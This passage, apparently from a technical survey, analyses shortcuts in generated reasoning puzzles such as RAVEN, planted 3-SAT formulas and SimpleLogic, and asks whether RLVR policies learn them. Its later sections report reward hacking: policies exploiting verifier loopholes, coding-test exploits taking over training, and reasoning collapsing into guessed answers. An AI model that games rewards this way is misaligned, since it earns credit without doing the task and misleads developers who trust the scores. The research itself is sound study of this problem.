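Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) argue in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* that filtering or reweighting cannot remove every misleading correlation without destroying the task. In their first example, the training data has two positive phrases, "very good" and "not bad", and two negative ones, "very bad" and "not good". As with the code words that Feng and colleagues added to sentences, no single word predicts the label. A model can still memorise the four phrases without understanding negation, and it will then fail on "not very good".

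Balancing pairs of words as well can make a task unlearnable, as their second example shows. The task is to say whether two binary digits differ, so 01 and 10 have the answer 1, and 00 and 11 have the answer 0. Neither digit alone predicts the answer, but the pair determines it. Balancing the pairs would require each one to occur equally often with both answers, which would leave nothing to learn. In general, balancing every combination of words up to the length of the longest text removes all the information about the answers.

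They also point out that datasets built by adversarial filtering did not stay hard for long. The best early score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, was 47 percent, and a later model reached 93 percent. They interpret this as an arms race in which bigger models find subtler correlations. Scores may also have risen because the models became better at the task itself.

The argument about combinations applies to generated puzzles too, because the full prompt has to determine the answer. Balancing can still be useful, but the developer has to choose what to balance. When the puzzle asks whether a path exists in a network, the starting point's number shouldn't help predict the answer, so balancing it is safe. But in the leg-counting puzzle, prompts that mention a bee tend to have higher totals because bees have six legs, and a filter that removed this correlation would remove part of what the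 puzzle is meant to test.

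## Changing the generator so that the shortcut disappears

Deleting or down-weighting instances only helps if the shortcut sometimes fails. It never fails in the networks split into an odd half and an even half, so a filter based on comparing the two numbers would delete the whole task. But a developer who has the generator can fix this by adding one line of code that shuffles the numbers after the network is built. The network will still have two halves, but a solver will no longer be able to tell from a point's number which half it is in, so it will have to look at the links.

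When a generated task contains a shortcut, the cause is a particular random choice in the generator's code. The developer can find that choice, change it and rerun the baselines on a new batch. The rerun matters because a repair can remove one regularity and leave or create another. The curator of a fixed dataset can seldom make such a repair, because the shortcut may come from a habit that hundreds of crowdworkers shared.

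### Wrong options that give away the right one

RAVEN, a set of generated picture puzzles from 2019, shows how a small choice in a generator can spoil every puzzle it produces. Each puzzle is a three-by-three grid of shapes with the last cell missing, and the solver picks the missing cell from eight options. The generator made each wrong option by changing one attribute of the correct picture, such as its size, shape or colour. This seems a sensible way to make the wrong options hard to tell from the right one.

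Suppose the correct picture is a large black triangle. Two wrong options change its size, three change its shape and two change its colour. Of the eight options, six are large, five are triangles and six are black. A solver that picks the most common value of each attribute selects the large black triangle without using the grid.

In *Stratified Rule-Aware Network for Abstract Visual Reasoning*, Hu, Ma and colleagues (2021) tested image models that saw only the options, then built a corrected version of RAVEN called I-RAVEN. Its generator starts with the correct picture and adds a copy with one attribute changed, such as its size. It then copies both pictures with a second attribute changed, and copies all four with a third changed. Each of the three attributes now splits the eight options evenly, for example into four large and four small. Every option differs from three others in one attribute,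 from three in two attributes and from one in all three, so the correct picture no longer stands out.

The accuracies in percent, where chance is 12.5, were:

| Model and input | RAVEN | I-RAVEN |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, options only | 71.9 | 12.2 |
| CoPINet, options only | 94.2 | 14.2 |
| CoPINet, grid and options | 91.4 | 46.1 |

CoPINet, a model designed for these puzzles, did slightly better on RAVEN without the grid than with it. Its score with the grid fell by half on I-RAVEN. Closer wrong options can't explain the drop, because all seven wrong options in RAVEN are one attribute away from the correct picture, while only three are in I-RAVEN. These models are now of historical interest, but a newer model could exploit the flaw in RAVEN's options just as easily.

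### Formulas with a hidden solution

A majority vote also works on 3-SAT, a much older kind of generated puzzle. A 3-SAT puzzle is a list of clauses such as "A or not-B or C". Each clause has three literals, which are variables or their negations, and is satisfied if at least one of them is true. The solver has to make each variable true or false so that every clause is satisfied.

The puzzle suits RLVR because a verifier can check an answer clause by clause, while finding one may take a long search. But if a generator draws clauses at random, formulas with more than about 4.26 clauses per variable almost never have a solution. Filtering out the unsolvable ones takes a full search of each formula, which limits how large the formulas can be. Many generators therefore plant a solution by choosing a value for every variable and then drawing only clauses that these values satisfy. *BeyondBench*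 (2025), a test of reasoning in language models, generates its formulas this way.

Planting a solution leaves a trace in the clauses. Any three variables can form eight different clauses, because each variable can appear with or without "not". The table groups these clauses by how many of their literals the hidden solution makes true.

| Agreeing literals per clause | Number of clauses | Total agreeing | Total disagreeing |
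|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

Across all eight clauses, 12 literals agree with the hidden solution and 12 disagree. The generator never uses the clause in the last row, because the hidden solution doesn't satisfy it. Excluding that clause's three disagreeing literals leaves 21 literals, 12 of which agree, so each literal agrees with the hidden solution 4 times in 7.

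A baseline solver can exploit this by taking a majority vote for each variable. It makes the variable true if it appears more often without "not" than with it, and false otherwise. At 4.26 clauses per variable, a typical variable appears 13 times, and the vote matches its hidden value 70 percent of the time. With 100 appearances, it would match about 93 percent of the time. Feldman, Perkins and Vempala (2014) report in *Subsampled Power Iteration* that the vote needs on the order of n log n clauses to recover the entire solution, where n is the number of variables.

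An assignment with 70 percent of the variables right will rarely satisfy every clause in a large formula, but it is a very good starting point for any method that improves an answer step by step.

### Removing the lean

Achlioptas, Jia and Moore proposed a repair in *Hiding Satisfying Assignments* (2004). Their generator hides two solutions that give every variable opposite values. It therefore has to leave out the clauses in the top row of the table as well as those in the bottom row. The remaining six clauses contain nine agreeing and nine disagreeing literals, so the vote gives no information about either solution.

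They compared these formulas with ordinary planted formulas and with random formulas that had no planted solution. The solver zChaff, which tries values and backtracks when they fail, needed between 100 and 100,000 times fewer choices on the ordinary planted formulas than on the random ones. With two hidden solutions, this advantage almost vanished. All three kinds were about equally hard for another solver, Satz, which always tries "false" first and so never used the lean toward the hidden solution. A developer who had tested the original generator only with Satz would have missed the problem.

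The repair was incomplete, because WalkSAT, which starts from random values and flips one variable at a time, still solved the new formulas in time that grew only polynomially with their size. Once a few variables happen to match one of the two hidden solutions, the clauses they share with other variables pull those variables towards the same solution.

A year later, Jia, Moore and Strain, in *Generating Hard Satisfiable Formulas by Hiding Solutions Deceptively*, went back to a single hidden solution and changed how often each clause appears. Their generator picks a clause with t agreeing literals with probability proportional to qᵗ, where q is a number below 1. This makes clauses with many agreeing literals rarer. Applying the weights q³, q² and q to the first three rows of the table gives

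agreeing: 3q³ + 6q² + 3q
disagreeing: 3q² + 6q

The two totals are equal when 3q³ + 3q² = 3q. Dividing by 3q leaves

q² + q = 1

which gives q ≈ 0.618. About 57 percent of clauses then have one agreeing literal, 35 percent have two and 7 percent have three, an average of 1.5 out of 3.

On these balanced formulas, zChaff took about as long as on random formulas with no planted solution. Survey propagation, a solver that passes messages between clauses and variables, solved ordinary planted formulas up to 5.6 clauses per variable and those with two hidden solutions up to about 4.8. It failed on the balanced ones at 4.25, the same ratio as on random formulas. WalkSAT's running time now grew exponentially with the number of variables.

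Jia and colleagues also tried smaller values of q, which make the formulas "deceptive". At q = 0.3, only 42 percent of literals agree with the hidden solution, so the majority vote tends to give variables the wrong value. These formulas were even harder for WalkSAT. Deceptive formulas are useful for testing solvers that nobody will retrain, but they would be a mistake in RLVR, where a policy could learn to do the opposite of the vote. For RLVR, half of the literals should agree with the hidden solution.

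A developer can also set the clause mix directly. *Target-Aware Data Augmentation for SAT Prediction* (2026) takes the number of literals that should agree in each clause from the clauses of an existing benchmark, then chooses which literals those are. For three-literal clauses, the lean disappears whenever an average of 1.5 literals per clause agree, but copying these numbers from a benchmark also copies any lean it has.

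### What is left after the repair

Balancing single literals doesn't balance pairs. In the repaired formulas, 93 percent of clauses have one or two literals that agree with the hidden solution, and two of the three pairs in each of those clauses have one literal that agrees and one that disagrees. These mixed pairs therefore make up 62 percent of all pairs, compared with 50 percent in a random formula. The method that Feldman and colleagues describe uses such correlations to recover the hidden solution from about n^(r/2) log n clauses, where r is the size of the smallest group of literals with a bias. Here r is 2, so the method again needs on the order of n log n clauses, although it is more complicated than counting.

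The generator can also balance the pairs by using only clauses with exactly one or exactly three agreeing literals, and drawing the four possible patterns with equal probability. Across the four patterns, six literals agree and six disagree, and six pairs are mixed and six are not. But every clause then has an odd number of agreeing literals, so each can be written as an equation, and a solver can find the solution by Gaussian elimination, the standard method for simultaneous linear equations. Ahmadi, Banihashem and colleagues (2026), in *Quiet Planting for k-SAT, Multiple Solutions of Arbitrary Geometry*, acknowledge this weakness in their own generator, which can hide many solutions at once, and say that a little noise mitigates it.

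A developer of reasoning puzzles doesn't need to remove every shortcut. Gaussian elimination on twenty variables is a long calculation, and a designer may be happy for a policy to learn it, but not to learn to count how often "not" appears in front of a variable. The baselines worth rerunning after a repair are those simple enough for the policy to find by chance, plus at least one slightly more sophisticated than the rule the repair was meant to defeat.

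### A current training set with the old lean

Two decades after these repairs, *SATURN* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained language models with GRPO on satisfiability puzzles. Its generator chooses a solution and draws uniformly from all the clauses that satisfy it, so the 4-in-7 lean should be present. The lean is weaker in some of the harder puzzles, which have longer clauses. With k literals per clause, the share of literals that agree with the chosen solution is 2^(k−1) / (2^k − 1), or 53 percent for four literals and 51 percent for six.

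In the smallest puzzles Liu and colleagues used, the lean matters less than the chance rate. Each puzzle has five variables and five clauses of three literals. Random values satisfy any one clause about seven times in eight, and all five clauses in 51 percent of puzzles. The 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 36.7 percent on a single attempt before training, which is worse than guessing, and 70.3 percent afterward. Some of that gain could come from learning to give a complete answer in the required format. A larger model started training on puzzles with thirteen clauses, which random values solve 17 percent of the time. It improved from 53.9 to 89.5 percent.

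Random guessing can't explain the gain on the hardest puzzles. Seven variables allow 128 choices of values, and with forty clauses just under two are solutions on average, including the planted one. Random values therefore succeed about 1.4 percent of the time, while the larger model improved from 2.3 to 8.6 percent. Liu and colleagues list only language models as baselines, so it isn't clear how much of this a majority vote would achieve. The vote has an advantage even without a planted solution, because giving each variable its more common sign satisfies more clauses than random values do. Changing the weights to qᵗ would remove the lean towards the hidden solution but not this general advantage. To remove that too, the developer needs more clauses per variable, or a filter that rejects formulas the vote solves.

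### Regularities that come from the task itself

The bias in planted formulas comes from how the generator draws clauses, but other regularities follow from the logic of the task and appear under almost any generator.

In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied this with SimpleLogic, a family of generated deduction puzzles. Each puzzle gives some facts ("Alice is smart"), some rules ("If smart, evil") and a query, and the solver says whether the query follows. The adjectives carry no meaning, and no puzzle needs a chain of more than six steps.

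Adding a rule can make a query provable but can never make a provable query unprovable. Puzzles with more rules are therefore more likely to have the answer "true". In one of the two main datasets, most answers were "true" once there were more than 40 rules, and with 80 rules, 92.7 percent were. Adding facts has the same effect. The answer is less likely to be "true" when the rules have more conditions on average, because a rule with more conditions is harder to trigger.

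The researchers trained BERT, a language model from 2018, on 560,000 of these puzzles. They had already shown, by setting its weights by hand, that BERT could solve every puzzle, but training did not produce such weights. BERT scored 95.5 percent on six-step puzzles from the generator it was trained on, which draws the rules at random and then works out the answer. It scored 57.3 percent on puzzles from a second generator, which fixes the answers and then draws rules consistent with them. Training on both generators together gave near-perfect scores on both. But when the researchers slightly altered the second generator, the score on six-step puzzles fell to 55.2 percent, so adding more generators does not remove the need to find the regularity.

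To remove the link between rule count and answer, they drew ten times as many puzzles as they needed and discarded the surplus, so that each rule count up to 80 had equal numbers of "true" and "false". They also kept the mix of rule counts as it was. Otherwise the long puzzles, which were the most lopsided, would nearly all have disappeared. These are the accuracies on six-step puzzles, in percent:

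| Training data | Original test | Balanced test | Second generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.5 | 88.3 | 57.3 |
| Rule count balanced | 97.0 | 94.4 | 68.1 |

The model trained on the original data lost seven points when the rule count stopped being informative, so it had been relying on the count. Balancing this one feature raised the score on the second generator by almost 11 points. That score is still far below the original test score, and the remaining features probably account for part of the gap. These results come from supervised training of a small and now very old model, so they are better evidence that the regularities exist than that a current policy would learn them.

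Removing several features together soon requires generating many more puzzles. If only a share s of the puzzles with some combination of features has the rarer answer, the developer must generate about 0.5/s puzzles for each one kept, so that half of those kept have that answer. Of the puzzles with 15 facts, 90.8 percent are "true", so the developer must generate at least 5.5 puzzles for each one kept. Among those that also average about 2.7 conditions per rule, 97.5 percent are "true" and the number rises to 20. If they also have exactly 58 rules, 99.1 percent are "true" and the number is 55.6. These numbers are lower bounds, because other combinations may be more lopsided. Zhang and colleagues conclude that removing all such features jointly is infeasible, especially since nobody can list them all.

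### Building instances in pairs

That conclusion applies when a generator draws puzzles and discards most of them. A generator can instead build puzzles in pairs with opposite answers. For example, it could take a puzzle whose query is provable, change the conclusion of one rule in the proof, and check that no other proof remains. The new puzzle has the same number of facts, rules and conditions as the original, so none of these three features can distinguish the two, and neither can any other feature they share, even one nobody has thought of.

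Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, tested twelve language models on whether a formula is satisfiable, meaning that it has a solution. They found that models could get high accuracy while calling most formulas satisfiable. They then built pairs of formulas that differ minimally, one satisfiable and one not, and counted a pair as correct only if the model got both right. Always answering "satisfiable" scores zero this way, and flipping a coin scores 25 percent. In training, including both members of each pair may be enough, because any rule based on features they share is then only 50 percent accurate.

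The change can introduce a new shortcut. If the generator always breaks a proof by inserting an adjective that appears nowhere else in the puzzle, a policy can identify broken proofs by looking for such an adjective. Choosing the replacement from adjectives already in the puzzle would avoid this, and a probe trained on the finished puzzles could check for other shortcuts.

Changing the generator's settings is cruder but sometimes sufficient. *Natural Language Satisfiability* (2025) studies puzzles in which the solver decides whether a set of sentences can all be true. For two of its puzzle types, the chance that they can is near 50 percent only when the ratio of sentences to nouns falls within a narrow band. Outside the band, a program can usually guess the answer by counting sentences and nouns. A developer can keep the generator inside the band, but the puzzles will be less varied.

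### Searching for instances that defeat a heuristic

All these repairs start from a known regularity. A developer can also start from a heuristic and look for instances on which it does badly. Massoudi and colleagues graded finished instances by how far a greedy method fell short, but a developer can search directly for instances with a large shortfall.

In *The Art of Being Difficult*, Nikoleit, Anand and colleagues (2026) have a language model write programs that produce such instances. They score each instance by dividing the cost of the heuristic's solution by the optimal cost. The model tries to improve an earlier program over many rounds, and the researchers then simplify the best programs by hand. They aimed to prove how badly well-known heuristics can fail, and they set new records on four problems.

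One of these is bin packing, which asks for the fewest bins of size 1 that will hold a list of items. The best-fit heuristic puts each item into the fullest bin that still has room. On the worst list previously known, best-fit needed on average 1.3 times as many bins as necessary when it took the items in random order. The new construction approaches 1.5 times. A small example has six items of size 1/6 and seven of size 1/7. Each group fills one bin exactly, so two bins are enough. In random order, best-fit nearly always mixes the sizes, which leaves gaps, so it needs a third bin.

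This instance is a problem in a training set because the rule "put equal sizes together" solves it perfectly, along with every other instance built the same way. A policy trained on thousands of them could earn full reward with that rule and learn nothing about packing in general. Ordinary local search, which makes small random changes to the item sizes and keeps improvements, found an instance almost as good, with a ratio of 1.478. That instance has thirteen different sizes and no visible pattern, which makes it less useful for a proof but probably better for training.

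This narrowing can create a new shortcut. In the coin puzzle, the greedy rule is right on 76 percent of targets and uses exactly one coin too many on the rest. If a developer searches for the targets where it fails, trains only on those, and asks for the smallest number of coins, a policy can run the greedy rule and subtract one. This earns full reward on the training set but is wrong on every target where greedy was right.

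Gungordu, Xiong and Fekri (2026), in *MOSAIC*, guard against part of this by searching for variety as well as failure. Their system evolves heuristics and instances together. Given two heuristics, it looks for instances on which the first beats the second, and then for the reverse. It stores the results in a grid whose axes are structural features of the instances, with at most three instances per cell, and its objective rewards filling new cells. They report that the instances cover more of the grid, and separate heuristics more sharply, than those from earlier evolutionary methods. The system is meant for designing heuristics, so its instances would need testing before anyone could assume they make good training data. The grid also encourages variety only in the features on its axes, so instances can fill it and still share a pattern that no axis measures.

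A simpler safeguard is to mix the instances from the search with ordinary ones, so that a policy can't rely on the heuristic being wrong. In the coin puzzle, if greedy fails on half the targets, the greedy count and the greedy count minus one are each right half the time. A policy could still learn which targets make greedy fail, since they are exactly those that are 6 or more and leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 4. Drawing new coin values for each instance would remove that pattern, but the developer would have to rerun the baselines on the new mixture.

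## How well baseline audits predict what reinforcement learning learns

A policy that followed the greedy rule in the coin puzzle would collect 76 percent of the reward, but GRPO would not necessarily produce such a policy. To decide whether a generator is worth repairing, a developer needs to know how often policies learn the shortcuts that baselines find.

### What a test of prediction needs

To test whether baseline audits predict what reinforcement learning learns, researchers have to audit the tasks before training. They should write down the baselines, their scores and the shortcuts they expect before they see any trained policy. Otherwise, someone with thirty candidate rules can nearly always find one that fits the policy's answers.

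The researchers then have to compare the policy with the baseline on instances where the baseline is wrong. A policy that is right on 90 percent of coin targets must agree with the greedy rule on at least 66 percent of them, even if it never uses the rule, because both are right so often. Targets where the rule fails, such as 6, 10 and 14, are more informative, because a policy that doesn't use the rule is unlikely to keep making the same mistakes. When a shortcut never fails on the training task, as with the odd and even halves of the network puzzle, the researchers have to build a test batch where it fails, for example by shuffling the numbers.

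The test also needs controls. The researchers should score the starting model, which may already make greedy mistakes, and train a second copy of it on a repaired version of the task. They also need tasks on which the baselines do badly. If policies used shortcuts just as often on those tasks, a high baseline score would not predict shortcut use.

No published study appears to have done all this on generated reasoning tasks. In supervised learning, researchers have at least tested models on examples where the baseline gives the wrong answer, with mixed results. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) took language inference instances that a partial-input baseline got right and edited the context so that the correct label changed. Models trained on the full input still used the context, even when the rest of the instance pointed strongly to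 the old label. However, BERT relied on the number of rules when solving SimpleLogic deduction puzzles.

### The closest test so far

Xin (2026), in *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut*, audited an RLVR training set before training policies on it. The set, GooseReason-0.7M, has 700,000 multiple-choice questions on maths, code and science. In each question, part of a real text is hidden, and the options are the hidden part and wrong alternatives written by a language model. A policy might therefore learn to pick whichever option sounds human-written.

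Xin trained a probe on five surface statistics, such as the share of rare words in an option. Given a random correct option and a random wrong one, the probe ranked the correct one higher 56.2 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. On code, the figure was 41.6 percent. In all ten code questions that Xin checked by hand, the wrong option was a copy of the correct one with a single change, such as < turned into >.

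Xin tested whether a policy would exploit the difference by making a control version of the data, paraphrasing the options or, in code, renaming variables and changing the formatting. Xin trained one copy of Qwen3-1.7B on the original data and another on the control version. Both models then answered paraphrased test questions, with and without one wrong option restored to its original wording. Restoring that option lowered accuracy by 2.1 points for the model trained on the original data and by 2.7 points for the control model, so the test showed no sign that the original data had taught a shortcut.

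The steps were done in the right order, but the result is weak evidence. Training lasted 60 steps, with two responses per group and at most 16 tokens per response, which left no room for written reasoning. On unaltered questions, the two models scored 28.3 and 29.9 percent, against 25 percent for guessing, so neither had learned much. Some shortcuts also appear only later in training. Helff and colleagues found that one model began to exploit the verifier only after extended RLVR training. A language model had written the restored option too, so a policy that favored human-written text would have no obvious reason to choose it.

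The shortcut would also have improved accuracy very little. If the probe's scores are normally distributed, choosing the highest-scoring of four options would be right about 31 percent of the time. Xin presents the result as a detectable pattern that went unused, but a developer could equally have used the audit to predict, correctly, that the model would hardly use the shortcut.

### A model with two strategies

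A toy model illustrates why a baseline's score can't by itself predict whether reinforcement learning will learn the baseline's heuristic. The model leaves out most of what happens in real training.

Suppose the policy handles each instance in one of two ways. With probability p, it uses a shortcut that is right a share s of the time. Otherwise it reasons, and is right a share r of the time. Its average reward is

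J = ps + (1 − p)r

Training adjusts the log-odds of using the shortcut, z = log(p / (1 − p)). A small increase in z raises p by p(1 − p) times as much, and a small increase in p raises the reward by s − r times as much. If training climbs the average reward by the steepest route, the log-odds therefore grow at the rate

dz/dt = p(1 − p)(s − r)

The audit measures s. The other two quantities, p and r, belong to the policy. This table gives the time until the policy uses the shortcut on half of all instances, in arbitrary units that depend on the learning rate:

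| Shortcut right (s) | Reasoning right (r) | Shortcut use at the start (p) | Time to reach half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 1% | 270 |
| 60% | 20% | 10% | 33 |
| 40% | 20% | 10% | 66 |
| 60% | 70% | 10% | never |

A developer can't tell from baseline scores alone which shortcut a policy will learn. If the policy rarely tries a shortcut that scores 60 percent, a 40 percent shortcut that it already uses on a tenth of instances becomes dominant in a quarter of the time the first would take. If the policy reasons correctly 70 percent of the time, it uses the 60 percent shortcut less and less.

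Reasoning usually improves during training, so a shortcut can become dominant only if it spreads before reasoning is as accurate. Suppose r rises steadily from 20 to 60 percent over the first 100 units. A 60 percent shortcut that is initially used on 1 percent of instances climbs only to about 1.2 percent, then declines if reasoning keeps improving. If it starts at 10 percent, it passes half after 42 units and reaches about 80 percent. The second case overstates how fast reasoning would improve, because a policy that mostly uses the shortcut gets little training in reasoning.

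In *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026), Barzilai, Wolf and Basri prove a more general result. Their policy chooses one of several fixed operations at each step of its reasoning, and it learns only from correct responses. They define the task-advantage ratio ρ as the chance of success if the policy chooses operation A at that step, divided by the chance if it doesn't. The expected push towards A is proportional to

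P(A | success) × (1 − P(A)) × (1 − 1/ρ)

so training favours A when ρ is above 1 and suppresses it when ρ is below 1. In the toy model, A is the shortcut, P(A | success) is ps/J and ρ is s/r. Substituting these gives p(1 − p)(s − r)/J, which is the toy model's rate divided by the overall success rate. The push is therefore stronger when the policy rarely succeeds.

They also give an example where training settles on a method that is right only half the time, although the policy could have learned one that is always right. The prompt is the digit 1 or 2, with equal probability, and the policy writes two digits. The verifier accepts "1 1" after either prompt, but "2 2" only after the prompt 1. Suppose the untrained policy writes each digit as a 1 with probability p₀. If its first digit is 1, it succeeds with probability p₀, because the second digit must also be 1. If its first digit is 2, it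 succeeds with probability (1 − p₀)/2. These probabilities are equal when p₀ is one third. If p₀ is lower, training makes 2s more common until the policy always writes "2 2", which earns half the available reward.

A baseline that always writes "2 2" scores 50 percent regardless of which policy the developer is about to train. But the outcome of training depends on whether the policy can complete the better method, which earns reward only when completed. Similarly, a policy that gets nine of ten reasoning steps right may earn nothing.

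The toy model assumes that training changes how often the policy uses each strategy but not how well each one works. Chen, Li and Zou (2025), in *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, found roughly this on countdown, where the solver adds and subtracts given numbers to reach a target. They sorted responses into patterns and found that after RLVR the model used the most successful pattern much more often, while each pattern's success rate stayed about the same. Success rates were not always as stable on their other tasks. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives related equations for competing strategies, and suggests that training tends to replace correct strategies that are hard and specialised with easier ones.

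GRPO doesn't follow the gradient of average reward exactly, because it rescales the advantages and limits the size of each update. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues tested it on a choice between two options with the same average reward, where the toy model predicts no drift. GRPO drifted towards whichever option was more likely at the start, while a plain policy gradient method did not. A shortcut that the policy already favours may therefore become more likely even when it earns no more reward than reasoning.

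### What the starting policy already does

If uptake depends on p and r as well as s, a developer should measure the starting policy before training. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested a prediction of this kind. Their verifier was a language model that wrongly accepted certain strings, such as a lone bracket, as correct answers. They multiplied how often the starting policy produced each string by how often the verifier accepted it, which corresponds to p times s.

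Policies began to exploit a string in 12 of the main training runs. In all 12, the product of the verifier's acceptance rate and the policy's own rate had identified the string that the policy exploited first. The verifier's acceptance rate alone identified it in 6 runs, and the policy's own rate alone in 2. The researchers also recorded predictions before ten further runs and were right about nine.

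The untouched policy produced such strings in only 19 of 174,760 responses, and in three runs without seeding, no string became common within 300 steps. The researchers had to fine-tune the policy on the strings before it would exploit them. A large flaw in a verifier can therefore do no harm for a long time, because the policy rarely produces the responses that would exploit it.

Policies should find shortcuts in generated puzzles much more easily than the rare strings in this experiment. In the detector task, a policy that guesses at random among "on", "off" and "undetermined" already outputs "on" a third of the time. The experiment supports the method of prediction, but because its strings were rare, it is not evidence that policies seldom find shortcuts. It also used only one small policy, with 1.5 billion parameters.

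Exploitation occurred only on hard prompts, which the starting policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts, and never on prompts it had solved five to seven times. An accepted string earned an advantage about 2.6 times as large on hard prompts, because most of the other responses in its group had failed. This agrees with the toy model, where a shortcut gains faster when reasoning rarely works.

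For a generated puzzle, a developer can estimate p and r from instances where the baseline is wrong. Suppose the greedy rule fails on coin targets such as 6, 10 and 14, and on these the starting policy gives the rule's answer 30 percent of the time, the correct answer 25 percent and another wrong answer 45 percent. If every greedy answer comes from using the rule, p is 0.30. The policy reasons the other 70 percent of the time and is right in 25 of those 70 cases, so r is about 0.357. The greedy rule is right on 76 percent of all targets. If reasoning works equally well on the other targets, the log-odds of using the greedy rule grow at 0.3 × 0.7 × (0.76 − 0.357), or about 0.085.

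A stronger policy might give the greedy answer on 5 percent of these targets and the correct one on 60 percent. Then r is 63 percent and the rate is about 0.006, which is 14 times lower. The task and the baseline's score are the same in both cases, but repairing the generator is much more urgent for the weaker policy.

The starting policy doesn't fully determine the outcome either. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied when exploits take over in coding tasks, and found that a policy with a higher initial exploit rate sometimes took longer to reach the point where half its responses were exploits. The timing also depended on the order of the prompts, the number of responses per prompt and the learning rate. Sampling more responses per prompt or putting easy prompts first made exploits take over sooner.

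*SimHack* fitted a simulator to ten training runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then used it to predict the median takeover time for a 4-billion-parameter model under eight other training set-ups. The average error was 11.3 percent, compared with 23.5 percent for estimates from five real runs of each set-up. A developer of puzzle generators could similarly train a small model first and check which shortcuts it learns, although *SimHack* covers only exploits of coding tests. Model size can also matter. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model learned to exploit a coding task through reinforcement learning alone, while a 7-billion-parameter model needed supervised fine-tuning first.

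Even a perfectly predictive cue may have no effect. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained agents on 500 factual questions and 500 maths problems. The agents could search the web or run Python. In some runs, every factual question had a tag resembling a web index entry, and in others, every maths problem had a tag such as "[CODE]". Each tag identified the type of question perfectly but had nothing to do with whether the agent needed the tool.

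After GRPO training, adding the web index tag to school maths problems raised the share on which the agent searched the web from 0.9 to 40.1 percent. The code tags hardly changed how often it ran Python on factual questions. The agent had learned to answer factual questions by searching, raising its accuracy from about 45 to 75 percent, but had made almost no progress at maths. The tag's meaning also mattered. When Yang and colleagues put code tags on the factual questions, these tags raised searches on maths problems by at most 3.5 points.

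This seems to contradict the toy model, in which weak policies are the most likely to adopt shortcuts. But a cue that prompts a web search helps only an agent that can use the results. A shortcut can be much less accurate when the policy applies it than when the baseline does. For example, a program can easily count how often each variable appears with "not" in a long 3-SAT formula, but a language model may lose count.

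### Schedules and increasing sequences

Alam and Rastogi trained policies on two generated tasks, then looked for heuristics. One task was activity scheduling, and the other was finding the longest increasing subsequence of a list, as in the earlier four-number example, but with 5 to 16 numbers. They generated 2,000 instances of each task, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO for 120 updates, and tested it on list lengths not seen in training. Half the prompts included a hint describing a correct algorithm, but the hint made no noticeable difference to accuracy.

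They varied what the policy had to get right. The answer-only reward paid for the correct number of activities or the correct length of the subsequence, even if the policy chose the wrong items. A stricter reward required exactly the right items in order, and a more lenient version gave partial credit for a correct beginning. For scheduling, these are the percentages of test instances on which the most common response among 256 was right:

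| Reward | Number of activities | Exact schedule |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24 | 0.4 |
| Correct number | 68 | 34 |
| Exact schedule | 74 | 72 |
| Partial credit for the schedule | 75 | 71 |

The policy rewarded only for the number found the right number twice as often as the right schedule. Rewarding the schedule nearly closed this gap. The number is easy to guess because there are at most 16 activities, and the starting model found it for almost every instance when given 256 attempts. The exact schedule is harder to guess.

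The answer-only reward had a larger effect on the subsequence task. Within a few updates, the policy stopped writing out its reasoning, stated only a length, and gave nearly the same answer on every attempt. Alam and Rastogi then made 10 percent of the reward depend on format, including a section for reasoning. Responses stayed long, and nearly all of them contained Python code, compared with 35.1 percent for the starting model. But the policy didn't work through the code to get its answer, and its accuracy was similar to that of the answer-only policy. Both policies were poor at naming the numbers in the subsequence. Rewarding the sequence itself raised sequence accuracy from about 8 percent to 40 or 42 percent, depending on the version. Length accuracy rose less, from 58 percent to 70 or 63 percent, respectively.

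To find out how the policies arrived at a length, Alam and Rastogi trained a random forest to predict their answers from features of the list. These included the number of items, the count of record highs, the longest unbroken increasing run and the results of several approximate search methods. They scored the forest on lists it had not seen, using R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the average answer:

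| Policy | R² | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | −0.002 | 2.75 |
| Correct length | 0.741 | 0.27 |
| Exact sequence | 0.781 | 0.29 |
| Partial credit for the sequence | 0.841 | 0.23 |
| Correct length and format | 0.867 | 0.21 |

The table doesn't establish Alam and Rastogi's conclusion that RLVR amplified systematic heuristics, because it lacks a control. A solver that always found the correct length would probably be predictable from these features too. One of the approximate methods keeps up to three candidates as it searches, so it will often find the correct length for a short list. The policy trained with partial credit was both more accurate and easier for the forest to predict than the one trained on exact sequences, as one would expect if the features mostly tracked the correct length. Training the same forest on the correct lengths would show how high R² can go without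 any heuristics, but Alam and Rastogi don't report this.

The starting model is also a poor comparison, because its answers to the same list varied a lot between attempts, and nothing computed from the list can predict that variation. Training made the answers more consistent, which raises R² whether the policy learned a heuristic or the right method.

Lists on which a heuristic gives the wrong answer would be more informative. One of the printed examples is 797, 476, 335, 452, 606. The longest increasing subsequence is 335, 452, 606, so the correct answer is 3. Counting record highs gives 1, because nothing exceeds the first number. A policy that answers 1 on lists like this is probably counting record highs. An answer of 3 rules that out but doesn't prove that the policy is finding the longest increasing subsequence, since the longest unbroken increasing run also has length 3. With a generator,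 a developer can collect a thousand lists on which all three methods give different answers.

The collapse of written reasoning is better evidence of a problem than the forest is, although a model can also compute silently before giving a direct answer. The collapse occurred when the policy could earn its reward with a single small number. A baseline audit run beforehand, with a fixed guess for each list length and a count of record highs, would have shown how much reward crude rules could earn. Without those scores, nobody can tell whether 58 percent accuracy on the length is much better than such a rule achieves. A smaller set of experiments with Llama-3.1-8B showed the same trends, so the effect isn't limited to one model family.

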